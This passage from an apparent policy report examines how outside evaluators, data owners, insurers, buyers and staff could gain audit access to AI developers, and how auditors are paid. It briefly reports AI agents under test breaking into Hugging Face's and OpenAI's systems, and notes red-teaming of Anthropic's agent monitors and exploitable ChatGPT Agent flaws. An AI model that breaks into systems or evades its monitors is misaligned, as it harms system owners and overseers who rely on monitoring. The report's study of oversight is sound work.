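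Some companies have also begun to give evaluators enough access to test their internal defences. METR announced in March that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR has published a similar study of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They had to ask for data and then work out whether they had received enough.

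OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 80 transcripts of individual agents' actions, and later about 200 more. To check whether these were complete, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent one another. Fifteen concerned the attack, but only three of those came from agents whose transcripts the investigators had. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

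OpenAI then collected a much larger set and invited the investigators back. They now had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. A report based on the first set could have been confident and misleading. An evaluator who receives a company's selection of records needs a way to estimate what is missing, and enough time to ask for it.

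OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after that. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The investigators did not judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not verify it.

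Even with this limited scope, the investigators had far too much material to read. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, mostly to have AI agents analyse the transcripts. That amount is within the cost range Brundage and colleagues gave for an entire AAL-1 audit. Accepting the credits also raises a question about the investigators' independence, although they took no payment.

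The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but were not sure they would have noticed them. Future investigators should use another company's model where they can, although that would mean either sending one developer's secrets to a competitor or running the model somewhere secure.

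OpenAI received a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' original reasoning. The company allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admitted that this worry had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the report by Wijk and colleagues wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that legislators might have to require this after serious incidents.

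### Testing by government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test unreleased models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after their release. The two institutes then jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined abilities such as hacking and, for Claude, whether well-known tricks could defeat the model's safeguards.

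Governments have some advantages over a nonprofit. Their testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which a company's own staff may not have. Brundage and colleagues also mention trials in which government institutes went beyond ordinary early access and saw chains of thought and internal documents.

This work has led to fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

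It is harder to find out who controls these tests than who controls METR's. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluations usually took place under confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Developers' system cards sometimes mention outside testers without naming them or explaining their methods. A reader often cannot tell whether the institute or the company chose the questions, whether the company could cut the results, or what the testers asked for and did not get.

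Government institutes can't count on access either. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit its latest model to the British institute, one of the best-qualified evaluators in the world. Like METR, the institute has to consider whether a company will cooperate next time if it publishes criticism.

### Why companies limit access

Theft is the most serious concern. A stolen frontier model would let a competitor or a foreign government skip years of expensive research. Even partial access can leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words. A helpful-only model would also be useful to a criminal planning a cyberattack.

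Attackers can target evaluators too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key METR used to run a company's models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR found no evidence that they had reached sensitive information. But a thief with a key to an unreleased model without safeguards could do much more harm.

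An evaluator who works with several developers learns which methods succeed at each of them, and could pass on trade secrets without meaning to. Evaluations also take up staff time, because somebody at the company has to prepare the data, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers while the company was still investigating the attack.

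The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the companies' view. The Forum says outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test its claims by different methods, or supply expertise and labour that the developer lacks. It warns that repeating a company's tests can take a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible without trade secrets or equipment that the company cannot safely share.

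These are real drawbacks, but the Forum also leaves most of the important choices to developers, who decide when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them. Its definition of a third-party assessment includes work by specialists who only help a busy company finish its own testing. Such help may make a model safer without giving the public an independent check on the company.

### Keeping secrets while giving access

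Other industries have dealt with similar risks. When one company considers buying another, it may send a "clean team", whose members can read the seller's secrets but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give their employer an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could work similarly, reading the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, using computers that the company supplies and monitors, and dividing the work so that no single auditor sees everything.

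METR already limits what its own staff know. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

A company can protect its model by letting evaluators run certain analyses of the model's internal activity through a controlled connection, without giving them a copy. Charnock and colleagues also recommend logging every file an evaluator opens and using accounts that expire automatically. A single contact person at the company and standard terms that both sides can reuse would reduce the burden on staff.

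Secure hardware of the kind AVERI tried with Google goes further by hiding the test questions as well as the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the British institute have tried one version, a secure enclave (a sealed-off part of a computer chip), but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools must still become more efficient and easier to use before they can work reliably on a large scale.

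An enclave can protect a fixed set of questions better than an open-ended investigation. Wijk and colleagues kept asking for new things as they learned more about the attack, and they needed to talk to the people who had collected the data. For that kind of work, trusted investigators on the company's premises will probably remain more useful than any software.

None of these arrangements helps if a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle access disputes quickly. If a company still refuses without a good reason, they think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. This would put pressure only on a company that needs the auditor's approval.

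## Who could bargain with AI companies for access, and with what leverage?

A frontier developer loses little by turning away an evaluator, because it can sell a model without the evaluator's approval. A group that controls something the developer needs could withhold it if the developer refuses access. Authors and publishers own data, insurers provide coverage, large customers bring revenue, and employees do the work. Evaluators could also agree among themselves on the terms they will accept. A group's leverage depends on whether the developer can do without what the group provides, and on whether its members hold out when the developer offers some of them a separate deal.

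### Collective bargaining over information

Vincent and colleagues want people who produce information to bargain collectively with AI companies. A news investigation or a scientific dataset can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of a copy. Copyright and secrecy have kept prices higher. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to weaken copyright, because a model can extract much of a work's value without reproducing the parts the law protects. The companies with the most capital would then gain the most from everyone's information, and the people who produce it would have less reason to continue.

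Under their proposal, journalists, researchers or local communities would pool their information and appoint a trusted representative to negotiate over its use. People who pool personal data this way sometimes call their organization a data union. Members would also try to stop AI companies from collecting the information without a deal. Negotiations would cover payment, limits on how a company may use the data, and duties to report back. An association of hospitals, for example, might license patient records on condition that the developer reports dangerous medical advice and never uses the records to set insurance premiums.

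Vincent and colleagues also argue that AI models must be tested on information they weren't trained on, because a model can score well on questions from its training data. Hospitals that keep some cases private can use them to check a model's diagnoses with only ordinary access to the model. But an association that licensed its cases for training would have to hold some back permanently for testing.

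Contributing test material does not guarantee control over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. The paper also examines twelve African evaluation projects, in which groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access achieved at most partial independence.

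Vincent and colleagues expect regular dealings between companies and data intermediaries to create some accountability, and they urge AI safety advocates to support the campaign. But they do not propose an auditor or ask for a right to inspect a developer's security or failed safety tests, and they do not say who would check that the developer's reports were true. A data union could demand that right of inspection if the developer needed its data badly enough.

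### What data owners can still withhold

American copyright owners have less leverage if training on their work is fair use, which requires no permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that the courts had not settled this as of 5 November. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on claims by book authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won because the authors offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both decisions depended on the facts before each judge.

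Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw its models. The authors settled a strong claim for money and gained no continuing right to inspect the company.

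Owners won a more encouraging decision on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross Intelligence. Ross, now defunct, had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a search engine for court opinions. The Third Circuit was the first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the court's reasoning threatens other AI companies too.

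Mills goes further and reads the ruling as a general bar on unlicensed training wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed they were not deciding a case about generative AI, which produces new text or images. Lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning soon.

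Copyright owners who sue an AI company can gain access to its internal records before the court decides who is right. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news publishers and other copyright owners who had sued it. Few outside evaluators have seen anything comparable. But the owners may use the records only for the lawsuit, under confidentiality rules, and their access ends when the case does.

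Some collecting societies have begun to offer AI licences. The Swedish music society STIM launched one in September 2025 that requires AI companies to use outside software to trace how songs influence a model's output. This requirement resembles the reporting duties that Vincent and colleagues want, although it covers only music. In the same month, a group of web publishers launched the RSL Collective, modelled partly on ASCAP, to negotiate on behalf of websites. Such licences provide leverage only if large developers believe they need them.

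A developer can often do without any one archive. It can use material whose copyright has expired, pay people to write new examples, or train on text generated by other models. Its existing models also keep what they learned from earlier data. Recent news, unpublished research and private medical records are harder to replace, so their owners have more leverage than a novelist whose books are already in the training data.

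Publishers have also made separate deals. In 2024 News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed to license its journalism to OpenAI for a reported $250 million or more over five years. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI a few months earlier, and in 2025 it licensed its work to Amazon. The deals made sense for each publisher, but they left fewer publishers with a reason to hold out for common terms.

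People who contribute to a website may be unable to withhold their contributions. When the programming forum Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the users. The licence they had already granted the site did not let them take their work back. A data union therefore needs control of the data before a platform acquires the right to sell it.

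### Evaluators acting together

Evaluators have already formed an organization, the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum has twelve member organizations.

In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations with a checklist for evaluators to complete. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, evaluators need adequate access, computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. The minimum access is the ability to ask the model open-ended questions, which an ordinary customer can already do. Ideally, evaluators would also have access to the model's internals.

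The AI Evaluator Forum asked for much more in September 2026, after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. More than 100 people signed its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. They also want evaluators to be able to report directly to the company's board and publish their findings with only limited, temporary redactions. The signatories call for several organizations to evaluate each company, with protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even if the findings are unwelcome.

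The letter does not commit anyone to refuse work on worse terms, and its signatories signed as individuals. One member of the Forum, SecureBio, tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. If its access is inadequate, SecureBio says so in its public report. This warns readers, but the developer still gets an assessment. SecureBio reserves the right to decline work if its tests are too poorly protected against harmful use, but it does not list poor access as a reason to refuse.

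If evaluators did refuse, a developer would lose access to their specialist tests and the credibility of an outside evaluation. Some tests would be hard to replace. SecureBio, for example, keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody. But the developer could still run its own tests or hire a less demanding evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

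Evaluators also have a reason to accept poor terms rather than hold out together, because one that refuses may get no access to the next model. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 cannot remove this pressure. METR is less exposed to it than a commercial tester because donations fund it, but it still relies on developers for access.

Individual evaluators may have their own reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosure that one evaluator in its assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The checklist accurately recorded no simultaneous employment, because AEF-1 asks only about current jobs. Evaluators who bargain together would need rules for individuals as well as organizations.

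Developers need evaluators more than they used to. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key companies have committed to give outsiders access to their operations, and Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with evaluators. The six companies that pledged to the White House to hire auditors also have to find them soon. Few organizations can do the work well, so evaluators may have more bargaining power now than they will after large accounting and consulting firms enter the market.

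Evaluators could use their leverage to negotiate better contracts before the work begins. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that these contracts cover access rights, information security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. It also warns that no one can predict every kind of access an evaluator will need. The contract should therefore include a way to request more. It should also let the company revoke access only in cases such as a security breach, because a promise not to retaliate gives evaluators little protection if the company can end the visit whenever it likes.

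### Insurers

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of insurers' fear that the new electric lighting at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago would cause fires. With insurers' support, the electrical engineer William Henry Merrill opened a small testing laboratory in the city in 1894. Manufacturers sent it their products, and UL later sent inspectors into factories to check that the goods on sale matched the samples it had tested.

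The insurers' power over electric wire manufacturers was indirect and came through the manufacturers' customers, who needed fire insurance for their buildings. An insurer could charge more for a building with unapproved wiring or refuse to cover it, so builders had a reason to buy approved products. Local electrical codes also required approved equipment. Manufacturers let UL into their factories because they wanted to keep those customers.

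AI insurers have less influence over frontier developers so far. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid a fifth of Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz*. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay large claims. Unless the law requires insurance, a developer with billions of dollars can go without it if the terms are too intrusive.

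Insurers may have more success with businesses that use AI, much as they did with owners of buildings. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A business whose policy includes such a clause must bear the risk itself or buy separate cover, and the insurer providing that cover may ask for evidence about the model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup founded in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. One of its founders, Rajiv Dattani, used to be METR's chief operating officer and sits on its board, as Bak-Coleman notes.

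An insurer checks for losses it would have to pay. If a policy covers up to $50 million, the insurer loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $50 million one, so it has little financial reason to investigate the worst cases. It may also care more about how a customer uses a model than about how the developer trained it.

Competition can also weaken inspections, because an insurer that demands access may lose the customer to one that asks only for a questionnaire. Fire insurers reduced this problem through local associations that set common rates and rules, which helped them reward the use of approved equipment. AI insurers would need similar shared rules, or a law that made inspection a condition of cover.

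### Large buyers and governments

A bank or hospital can demand evidence before it buys an AI product, but Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* says many buyers settle for product demonstrations, benchmark reports and suppliers' own claims. Resaro sells AI testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because few customers can test a model themselves.

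A single hospital that refused to buy a frontier developer's model would barely affect the developer and could lose a useful tool. A group of hospitals would have more influence, especially if every member needed the same evidence about medical advice or privacy. But the group would weaken if a competitor offered a similar model with an acceptable audit, because its members could switch. That would still be a partial success, since the first developer would have lost business by refusing an audit.

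Governments already use their buying power to get access to cloud computing companies. Since 2011 the US government has run a programme called FedRAMP, under which a cloud provider normally has to let an outside assessor examine its security before federal agencies will use the service. Agencies can reuse the results, so each one does not have to negotiate its own inspection. FedRAMP covers only information security, but a government could set a similar condition for buying frontier models and extend the inspection to safety tests and the companies' internal use of AI.

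The money at stake is small for now. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their models for $1. Presumably they wanted the prestige of government work and more lucrative contracts later. A government that depends on a model might also hesitate to stop using it over a dispute about auditors.

Government buyers may want something other than safety. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Anthropic went to court. The US government had used its buying power against restrictions that Anthropic defended as safeguards, and even it could not quickly force the company to change its terms.

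### Company staff

Researchers and engineers can withhold their labour, and a developer would find it harder to replace them than to replace an evaluator. They also know which tests failed and which records an auditor should request. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The employees used their leverage to reverse a decision by the board responsible for overseeing him, and he was back within five days.

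Money helped to unite the employees, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival. The same interest could divide them in a campaign for audits. Someone whose shares are worth millions may not want an outsider to publish a damaging report just before a sale. An employee who feels strongly about safety can also move to another developer, which leaves the campaign with one fewer supporter inside the company.

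Staff have forced a company to give up a contract on ethical grounds. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse military drone footage with AI, and roughly a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It could do this without changing how it built its main products, whereas an audit with deep access would affect work across the company.

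Unions have bargained over AI, but mainly for people who use it or compete with it. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement stopped Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that the agreement did not settle whether studios could train models on writers' work. That review also cites a European study in which 20 per cent of unions in service industries reported a collective agreement on AI.

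American labour law would give AI companies' staff only partial help. It protects employees who act together over working conditions, but not supervisors, who may know most about a model's risks. An employer has to bargain with a union over pay and hours, but probably not over whether an outside auditor may inspect its products, unless the union can connect the inspection to employees' working conditions.

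Employees can also help an auditor without withholding their labor. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. OpenAI had recently dropped agreements under which former staff could have lost their shares for criticizing the company. A confidential route to the auditor requires much less unity than a strike, because a single employee can use it to reveal that records are missing.

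### When joint pressure breaks competition law

A publisher can refuse to license its archive to an AI company for almost any reason, but competing publishers who agree to refuse together may break the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing among competitors, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

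A boycott can be illegal even if its purpose is good. In 1983 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, agreed to take no new cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that they had illegally fixed prices, even if higher pay would have led to better legal defence. In 1978 the court had rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was necessary to keep buildings safe.

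The Court has also ruled on a joint refusal to share information. Dentists in Indiana agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which wanted to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists said insurers might misread the X-rays and deny patients care they needed. In 1986 the Court upheld a federal order against the agreement, because the dentists had denied their customers something that competition would probably have provided.

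Groups that want access to AI companies could use several exemptions or protections in American law, but each has gaps.

| Exemption or protection | Whom it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labour exemption | Employees and unions that bargain over working conditions | Usually excludes independent businesses, including many freelance authors |
| McCarran-Ferguson Act (1945) | Insurers, in business that the states regulate | Does not cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation |
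| Standards Development Organization Advancement Act (2004) | Qualifying standards bodies, which face lower damages if they notify the government | Does not protect the companies that take part |
| Lobbying doctrine | Anyone who joins others in asking the government for a law | Does not cover an economic boycott |
| State-action immunity | Private groups that carry out a state's policy | The state must set out the policy clearly and supervise the group |

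Insurers have some freedom to set terms jointly without engaging in a boycott. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court held that insurers boycott when they jointly refuse unrelated business as leverage, but not when they simply insist together on particular terms for a policy. Insurers could therefore perhaps agree to exclude AI disasters from a policy unless an auditor had inspected the developer, but they could not safely agree to deny the developer fire insurance for its offices until it let the auditor in.

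Copyright owners may license their work jointly if the arrangement has real benefits, such as saving users from thousands of separate negotiations. It helps if members can still make their own deals, as ASCAP's decree requires. An agreement to withhold all licences until a developer accepts a safety audit would be legally riskier, because the audit has little to do with making licences easier to buy.

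Evaluators are fairly safe legally when they publish a standard and each decides whether to follow it. A joint pledge to refuse any company that offered less than the standard would attract more legal scrutiny, even if the evaluators were nonprofits, and agreeing on common fees would be riskier still. A developer harmed by an illegal boycott could sue for three times its losses. Few evaluators could afford even to defend such a case, so the risk alone might keep them from acting together.

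Buyers that compete with one another also need to be careful about antitrust law, although joint purchasing is often lawful. Under US guidance for health care, withdrawn in 2023, the antitrust agencies generally would not challenge a buying group if it bought less than 35 per cent of the product and the joint purchases cost less than 20 per cent of each member's revenue. The antitrust laws do not apply to the US government, so federal agencies could already set common conditions for access without this risk.

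Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to publish a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which information producers could bargain together without fear of prosecution. They also suggest that US states could use state-action immunity to permit more joint bargaining. Congress has considered but never passed a narrower exemption, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would let news publishers negotiate jointly with the largest online platforms.

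The EU and Australia have gone further. Since 2022 the European Commission has said that it will not act against self-employed people who work alone, such as freelance journalists, if they bargain together over working conditions with a company whose annual turnover exceeds €2 million. Every frontier developer is far above that threshold. Since 2021 Australia has let businesses with a turnover below A$10 million bargain collectively once they file a short notice. The exemption does not cover collective boycotts, so members of a bargaining group cannot agree to refuse to deal with a company.

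A safe harbour for evaluators could be narrower than the one Vincent and colleagues propose, covering access, confidentiality and the right to publish, but not fees. Any qualified evaluator could join the group it protects. To give that group real leverage, the safe harbour would also have to let members jointly refuse assessments that don't meet the published conditions. Even without a safe harbour, evaluators, insurers and data owners can lawfully lobby together for a law requiring developers to grant access.

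## Who should pay the auditor?

Even if a law gave auditors access to AI companies, someone would still have to pay them. In most industries the audited company chooses its own auditor and pays it, an arrangement called auditee-pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market that worked any other way. This is convenient because the company has the money and needs the audit, but it makes the auditor depend for income on a client that may not want to hear the truth.

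### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious failing and is deciding whether to report it. If the auditor cares only about money, it gains by reporting the failing only if

d × P > q × F

Here d is the chance that someone later discovers the hidden failing and traces it to the auditor, and P is the penalty the auditor would then suffer. An honest report raises the chance of losing the client by q, and F is the value of that client's future fees. The left side is the auditor's expected loss from hiding the failing, and the right side is its expected loss from reporting it.

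If d is 0.1, P is $20 million, q is 0.5 and F is $10 million, hiding the failing costs the auditor an average of $2 million, while reporting it costs an average of $5 million, or $3 million more. Reporting would cost less than hiding if d rose above 0.25 or q fell below 0.2.

| Change to the arrangement | Expected cost of hiding | Expected cost of reporting | Better choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
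| None | $2 million | $5 million | Hide |
| An outside body assigns auditors at random, and clients cannot dismiss them (q = 0) | $2 million | $0 | Report |
| A second team repeats part of the work (d = 0.3) | $6 million | $5 million | Report |
| A ban on selling consulting to the client halves its future fees (F = $5 million) | $2 million | $2.5 million | Hide |

Random assignment works well in this example because the client can no longer reward or punish the auditor by choosing whom to hire. The client could still offer a bribe, but it would have to pay more than $2 million to make hiding the failing worthwhile for the auditor. If a second team also repeated part of the work, the bribe would have to exceed $6 million.

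Larger penalties are less reliable. An auditor with $5 million in the bank cannot pay $20 million in damages, so raising the penalty above $5 million would do little more to deter it. After an AI disaster, it might also be hard to prove that the auditor had known about the flaw that caused it, which would keep d low.

The inequality leaves out professional pride, which makes many auditors honest even when honesty costs them money. It also applies only once the auditor has found the failing, and a lazy or underpaid auditor can avoid the dilemma by not looking for failings.

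### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

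The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random, assigned an auditor to each, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors.

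At the plants that chose their own auditors, 7 per cent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59 per cent of their readings were above it. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator used those penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

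Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time. These firms reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so replacing bad auditors with good ones cannot fully explain the improvement.

The experiment does not show which part of the arrangement mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, flat pay and repeat checks together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. They also warned that the results might weaken over time if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

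An AI audit would be harder to check than a pollution reading. A second team could rerun some of the auditor's tests, or see whether the company's records supported the auditor's findings. But two competent teams might disagree about whether a safeguard was adequate. A bonus for matching the second team's answer would then encourage auditors to guess that answer instead of using their own judgement.

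### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

Fixing an auditor's fee does not make the auditor independent if the client can still shop around. New York State sets the price of a vehicle emissions test, but drivers choose where to have it done. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages, car dealers and other sites. With each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, a car's chance of passing rose by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so that rise is about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

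Sites that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's site, did not become more lenient when there were more testing sites nearby. This makes it more likely that the public sites were competing for customers and not simply learning tricks from one another. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same site the following year. The test cost between $11 and $27, but a garage that lost the driver could also lose thousands of dollars in repair work.

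Newly opened sites were especially lenient when they faced competition. If the market for AI audits grows quickly, new audit firms could feel the same pressure to win their first clients. More auditors would ease the shortage of expertise, but they would also give a frontier developer more chances to find a lenient one.

Evidence from factory audits comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Clothing, toy and electronics brands often have auditors check their suppliers for unsafe buildings, child labour and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed 16,795 audits that one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid (an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5). They recorded 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the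 factory before. The study compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between factories do not explain these results.

The effect was much smaller than in Gujarat, probably in part because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory had less power to replace a strict auditor. The two settings differed in many other ways, but this comparison and the New York evidence together suggest that the choice of auditor matters at least as much as the source of the fee.

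Auditors' skill also matters. Short and colleagues found that a team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Some violations go unreported because auditors don't know how to find them, and a better way of paying auditors would not fix that.

### What happened when borrowers began to pay for ratings

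Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but Moody's began to charge borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, the difference disappeared.

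S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a rating category, but only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Because Moody's had rated the same bonds, Jiang and colleagues could rule out a general improvement in issuers' finances. The higher ratings saved the average issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

Ratings can be higher without being less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became better and quicker at predicting defaults after borrowers began paying them, compared with agencies paid by investors. This may be because borrowers shared more private information with an agency they had hired. If so, an AI developer might also be more open with an auditor it had chosen. An independently funded auditor could not count on that openness, so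 it would need a firm right of access.

Investors are not neutral either. Those who already own a bond want it to have a high rating, because that raises its price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their investor clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Donors to AI evaluators could have a similar influence. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe might prefer to fund people who share that fear, and an evaluator hoping for another grant could be tempted to exaggerate a danger.

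### Enron and the auditors' overseer

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. Enron was using a web of partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. In February 2001 senior people at Andersen discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, according to an email about the meeting. A few weeks later Andersen removed Carl Bass, one of its accounting specialists, from work on Enron after Enron complained about his objections.

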